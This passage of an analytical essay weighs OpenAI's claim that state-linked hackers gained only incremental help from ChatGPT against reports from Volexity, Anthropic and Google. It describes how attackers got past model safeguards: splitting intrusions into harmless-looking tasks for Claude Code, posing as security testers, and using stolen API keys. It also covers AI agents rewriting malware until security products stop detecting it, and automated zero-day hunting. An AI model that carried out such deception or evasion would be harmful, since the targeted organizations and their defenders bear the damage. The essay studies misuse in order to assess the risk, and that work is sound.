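| October 2024 | STORM-0817 | "Limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public non-AI tools |
| February 2025 | Possible North Korean groups | Responses offered no "novel capability" or were refusals |
| June 2025 | Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda | No evidence of "novel capabilities or directions" unavailable from public resources |
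| October 2025 | Korean-language operators | No evidence of novel capabilities "beyond what is already publicly available" |
| October 2025 | Chinese-speaking hackers | Mainly sought "incremental efficiency"; no evidence of capabilities beyond public techniques |

The February 2024 conclusion is about what GPT-4 could do. It draws on deliberate testing by experts, so it can cover tasks that the five groups never tried. It also implies that GPT-4 added something, however small, to what hackers could do without AI. The five cases add little support, because hackers who mostly ask basic questions will produce activity "consistent with" a limited model even if the model could do much more. OpenAI blurred this distinction in the post's subtitle, which attributes the conclusion to "our findings" and applies it to "our models" in general.

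The later comparison with public resources covers whether particular hackers could have found the help they got from ChatGPT elsewhere, but not how long that would have taken. If ChatGPT gives a hacker in one minute what would otherwise have taken a week to find, the hacker has still received nothing beyond public resources. The comparison also doesn't show what a more skilled person could have got from the same model. Its baseline differs from the one OpenAI used in February 2024, when it compared GPT-4 with tools that didn't use AI. "Publicly available resources" could include AI models that anyone can download, and as those models improve, the same help from ChatGPT becomes easier to find elsewhere.

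OpenAI did not always distinguish between these claims. In October 2024, it wrote that its models gave STORM-0817 limited capabilities "beyond what is already achievable" with public non-AI tools, but gave CyberAv3ngers only capabilities that were "already achievable" with them. Taken literally, this means the models gave STORM-0817 slightly more than those tools could, and gave CyberAv3ngers nothing more. The difference may just be loose wording, since both statements appear in the same report and refer back to earlier findings.

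The October 2025 phrase "incremental efficiency" refers to saving time and effort, a benefit that the public-resources claim leaves out. The two are compatible, since a hacker can work faster without learning anything that isn't already public. OpenAI did not measure how much time the Chinese-speaking hackers saved, and its wording mostly describes what they were trying to achieve. According to WPTV, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, made a broader claim to reporters, saying that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

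Whether a model gives hackers a new capability or only makes them more efficient depends partly on whose abilities OpenAI is judging. A model that can write Japanese gives a new ability to a hacker who can't, but it only saves time and money for a group that could have hired a translator.

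## Checking the findings against outside evidence

OpenAI judged scams by signs that victims had paid, and hacking by whether its models had given the attacker a novel capability. The scams would also look minor by the hacking standard, since OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year "primarily used AI as a scaling and efficiency tool". It still treated them as harmful because people had lost money. To judge hacking by its harm too, OpenAI would have needed to know whether the attackers had broken into anything, which it usually couldn't see. "Incremental" therefore describes the kind of help a model gave, and readers can infer little from it about the damage that followed.

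### From "no novel capability" to "little added harm"

OpenAI didn't claim that the hackers' use of ChatGPT was harmless, but a reader could easily reach that conclusion from its reports:

1. OpenAI saw no novel capability, so the hackers got none from its models.
2. Without a novel capability, the hackers could do only about as much as before.
3. AI therefore added little harm.

OpenAI could read the conversations of the accounts it banned, so it is fairly safe to infer what those hackers got from what OpenAI saw. The inference is less safe for hackers OpenAI never caught, or for code that someone took from several chats and assembled elsewhere.

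The inference from capability to output is much weaker, because it leaves out speed, language and scale. Suppose a group sends 100 phishing emails a week and 1% of them work, which gives it one new victim a week. With a model, the same staff can send 1,000 emails a week. These emails use no new technique and are clumsier, so only 0.5% work, but the group now gets five victims a week. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to scammers who use ChatGPT to chat with more people.

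Speed can also determine whether an attack works at all. When a software company releases a security fix, attackers race to exploit the flaw on computers that don't have the fix yet. A hacker who needs a month to write the exploit will find fewer of those computers than one who needs a day.

More output doesn't always mean more harm. A group that already has more stolen files than it can read gains little from stealing faster. This reasoning applies well to some of OpenAI's cases. If CyberAv3ngers could have found a default password with a search engine in a minute, ChatGPT added almost nothing.

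### Three accounts of the same hackers

The best direct check on the findings in OpenAI's October 2025 report comes from the case of the Chinese-speaking hackers, because two security firms studied overlapping activity from the victims' side.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, which doesn't mention AI, describes emails sent in April and May 2025 to investment analysts who specialized in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The sender claimed to represent an investment firm that didn't exist. Anyone who followed the link in the email and opened the download installed a simple program that let the hackers run commands on the computer. Proofpoint noticed typing errors in the commands used in a later campaign and concluded that a person was probably entering them by hand.

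Volexity, which detected the group's campaigns between June and August, found many signs of automation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, some emails mixed English, Mandarin and German in a single message. The hackers also bundled their malware with pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that automation had generated and sent some of the material with little or no human oversight, as quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Volexity left open whether this automation was a language model.

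OpenAI's and Volexity's accounts largely agree. OpenAI saw the hackers request emails in English, Chinese and Japanese, and Volexity found emails in those languages and in French and German. The hackers also asked ChatGPT for code to send commands over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and a version of their malware with that name appeared in mid-July. It was one of five versions that Volexity found between April and September. These frequent changes are consistent with OpenAI's view that the hackers wanted to code faster, though it is unknown how fast they would have worked without ChatGPT. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI cited Volexity's work to identify the group.

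OpenAI and Volexity differ mainly on whether the hackers used automation. OpenAI saw them researching it but couldn't confirm that they had used it, while Volexity thought they probably had, at least some of the time. OpenAI's phrase "incremental efficiency" therefore describes only the work done through ChatGPT. The hackers may have taken the more important step, automating the sending of emails, outside ChatGPT.

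It isn't clear that automation helped the group. Volexity said it didn't have enough data to judge whether the campaign had succeeded, but expected the volume of emails, up to 26 in three days, to create many opportunities to break in. However, an email that switches between three languages is easy to recognize as fake, so careless automation may have lost the group some victims.

### When the model does most of the work

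Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, publishes similar reports about its own Claude models. In August 2025 it described "vibe hacking", in which people directed Claude through intrusions and stayed closely involved. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which people did much less of the work.

A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defenses.

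Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

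These examples are more informative than the percentage. Anthropic based its estimate on request rates and patterns of activity but didn't publish a calculation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some security experts were skeptical. Claude also made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. But even a much lower percentage would mean the model was carrying out attacks as well as giving advice.

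This operation might well have counted as "no novel capability" under OpenAI's test. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Anthropic said their own programming "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". But they needed fewer people to use those tools against many targets at once. A test based only on whether a technique is publicly available can't distinguish a hacker who looks up a default password from one whose model runs most of an intrusion.

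Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI published its October report. So OpenAI's cases, in which people mostly used AI to speed up their own work, already didn't cover everything state-linked hackers did with AI. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings, which were about ChatGPT accounts.

By 2026 Anthropic was using a broader test. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which it published in September 2026, assessed how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to email to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware and, if so, kept rewriting the malware until the products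 no longer recognized it. The human operator mainly stepped in to refine the instructions. Anthropic gave no percentage for this case.

Attackers have long rewritten malware to avoid detection, but this used to take skilled people time, so each new detection rule slowed an attacker down. If a model can rewrite malware faster than security companies can write new rules, the companies lose much of that advantage.

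### Flaws that nobody had published

Some cases from 2026 seem to go beyond public resources. They involve zero-days, which are flaws that the software maker doesn't yet know about, so a hacker can't simply look them up.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a hacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, although they would still have needed a valid password. Google told the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. It inferred AI's involvement from the code's textbook formatting, long explanations and invented severity score. These features were good evidence that a model had helped, but they couldn't show how much it had done. Google didn't think the criminals had used its own model,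 Gemini.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, who automated the search for flaws in network devices. Their agents took apart the devices' software, suggested flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the devices. One of these automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and took control of at least four sites.

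None of these is a clear example of a government using an AI-discovered zero-day to break into a foreign target. Google's case involved criminals, the activist seems to have worked alone, and Anthropic didn't connect the students' group to a particular agency. But state-linked groups are working on similar methods. Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

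These cases are also unusual. Anthropic said it had picked its most notable and novel ones, and Google found that hackers most often use AI as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting, which is close to what OpenAI had described. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, or getting AI to coordinate the many steps of an attack, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill did. OpenAI's description may still fit most hackers who use AI but miss the few who can do the most damage with it.

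### OpenAI's interests and blind spots

OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its products give hackers little help, and it chooses the cases, judges them and keeps the conversations private. The reports from Anthropic and Google weaken this objection in one respect, since Anthropic has a similar interest and still published much worse news about its own model. But a dramatic report can also advertise a model's power, so companies may have reasons to exaggerate as well as to reassure. Claims that outsiders can check, such as the details of the Chinese phishing campaign, therefore deserve more weight than general statements about finding "no evidence".

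OpenAI is open about how little it can see, which makes its reports more honest but doesn't fill the gaps. Schneier predicted a move to local models, which would widen those gaps, and that move has partly happened.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, using locally run AI models and at least hundreds of staff. OpenAI learned of this activity only because the user pasted the reports into ChatGPT. The case involved propaganda and harassment, but hackers can switch models just as easily.

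Many attackers still use models that a company can monitor. The Russian and Chinese hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report relied on Claude, presumably because it was better than what they could run themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI described two Chinese propaganda operations that had used American AI to criticize American AI.

Attackers can also hide among a company's legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, for a month-long campaign, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware called QUIETVAULT that used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. In such cases, an AI company might see suspicious requests but connect them to the wrong person.

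### OpenAI's later ratings

OpenAI's assessments of its models changed quickly after the October 2025 report. The company rates new models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for judging dangerous capabilities. A "High" rating for cybersecurity means OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help with real attacks (Fortune, 2026).

In November 2025, OpenAI described its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating and expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A month later, OpenAI applied safeguards for High cybersecurity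 capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

Scores also rose sharply on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting weaknesses in a practice system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. These scores don't measure how often a model could break into a real company, where defenders may notice and respond, but they are a good reason not to apply a conclusion about GPT-4o, or even GPT-5, to later models.

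OpenAI's threat reports from February and June 2026 don't resolve the question. Neither lists a cyber operation among its cases, and OpenAI neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier conclusion in the opening summaries. The case closest to a cyber operation is "Silver Lining Playbook", in which users who were probably in China posed as consultants, drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts, and asked about face-swapping software. OpenAI called this "virtual targeting". Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, the lack of hacking cases doesn't show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

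### Counting the damage

Outside evidence about scams shows more clearly that people lost money than how much AI contributed. In August 2025, the FBI warned about the fake law firms in "False Witness", six months before OpenAI described them, and said they particularly targeted elderly people. The warning supports OpenAI's view that the scam was real and harmful, but it doesn't show how many victims the scammers would have reached without ChatGPT.

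Official loss figures for all online fraud include many scams that involved no AI, so they can't be used to estimate AI's effect. Counting only the complaints that mention AI would probably give too low a number, because victims usually can't tell that a scammer used a model to translate a message. A better estimate would come from comparing similar scam teams with and without AI and counting how many people replied and paid.

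Even the total damage from state-linked hacking is hard to express in money. Criminals often name a price for what they steal, as when one Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report took about 26 gigabytes of data from a company and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Spies usually want to keep a theft secret, and the victim may not notice it because the original files are still there.

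The Russian group that rewrote its malware with AI also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. The manufacturer might lose some sales. The harm to Ukraine could be much greater if the information helped Russian forces defeat the drones, or close to zero if they never used it.
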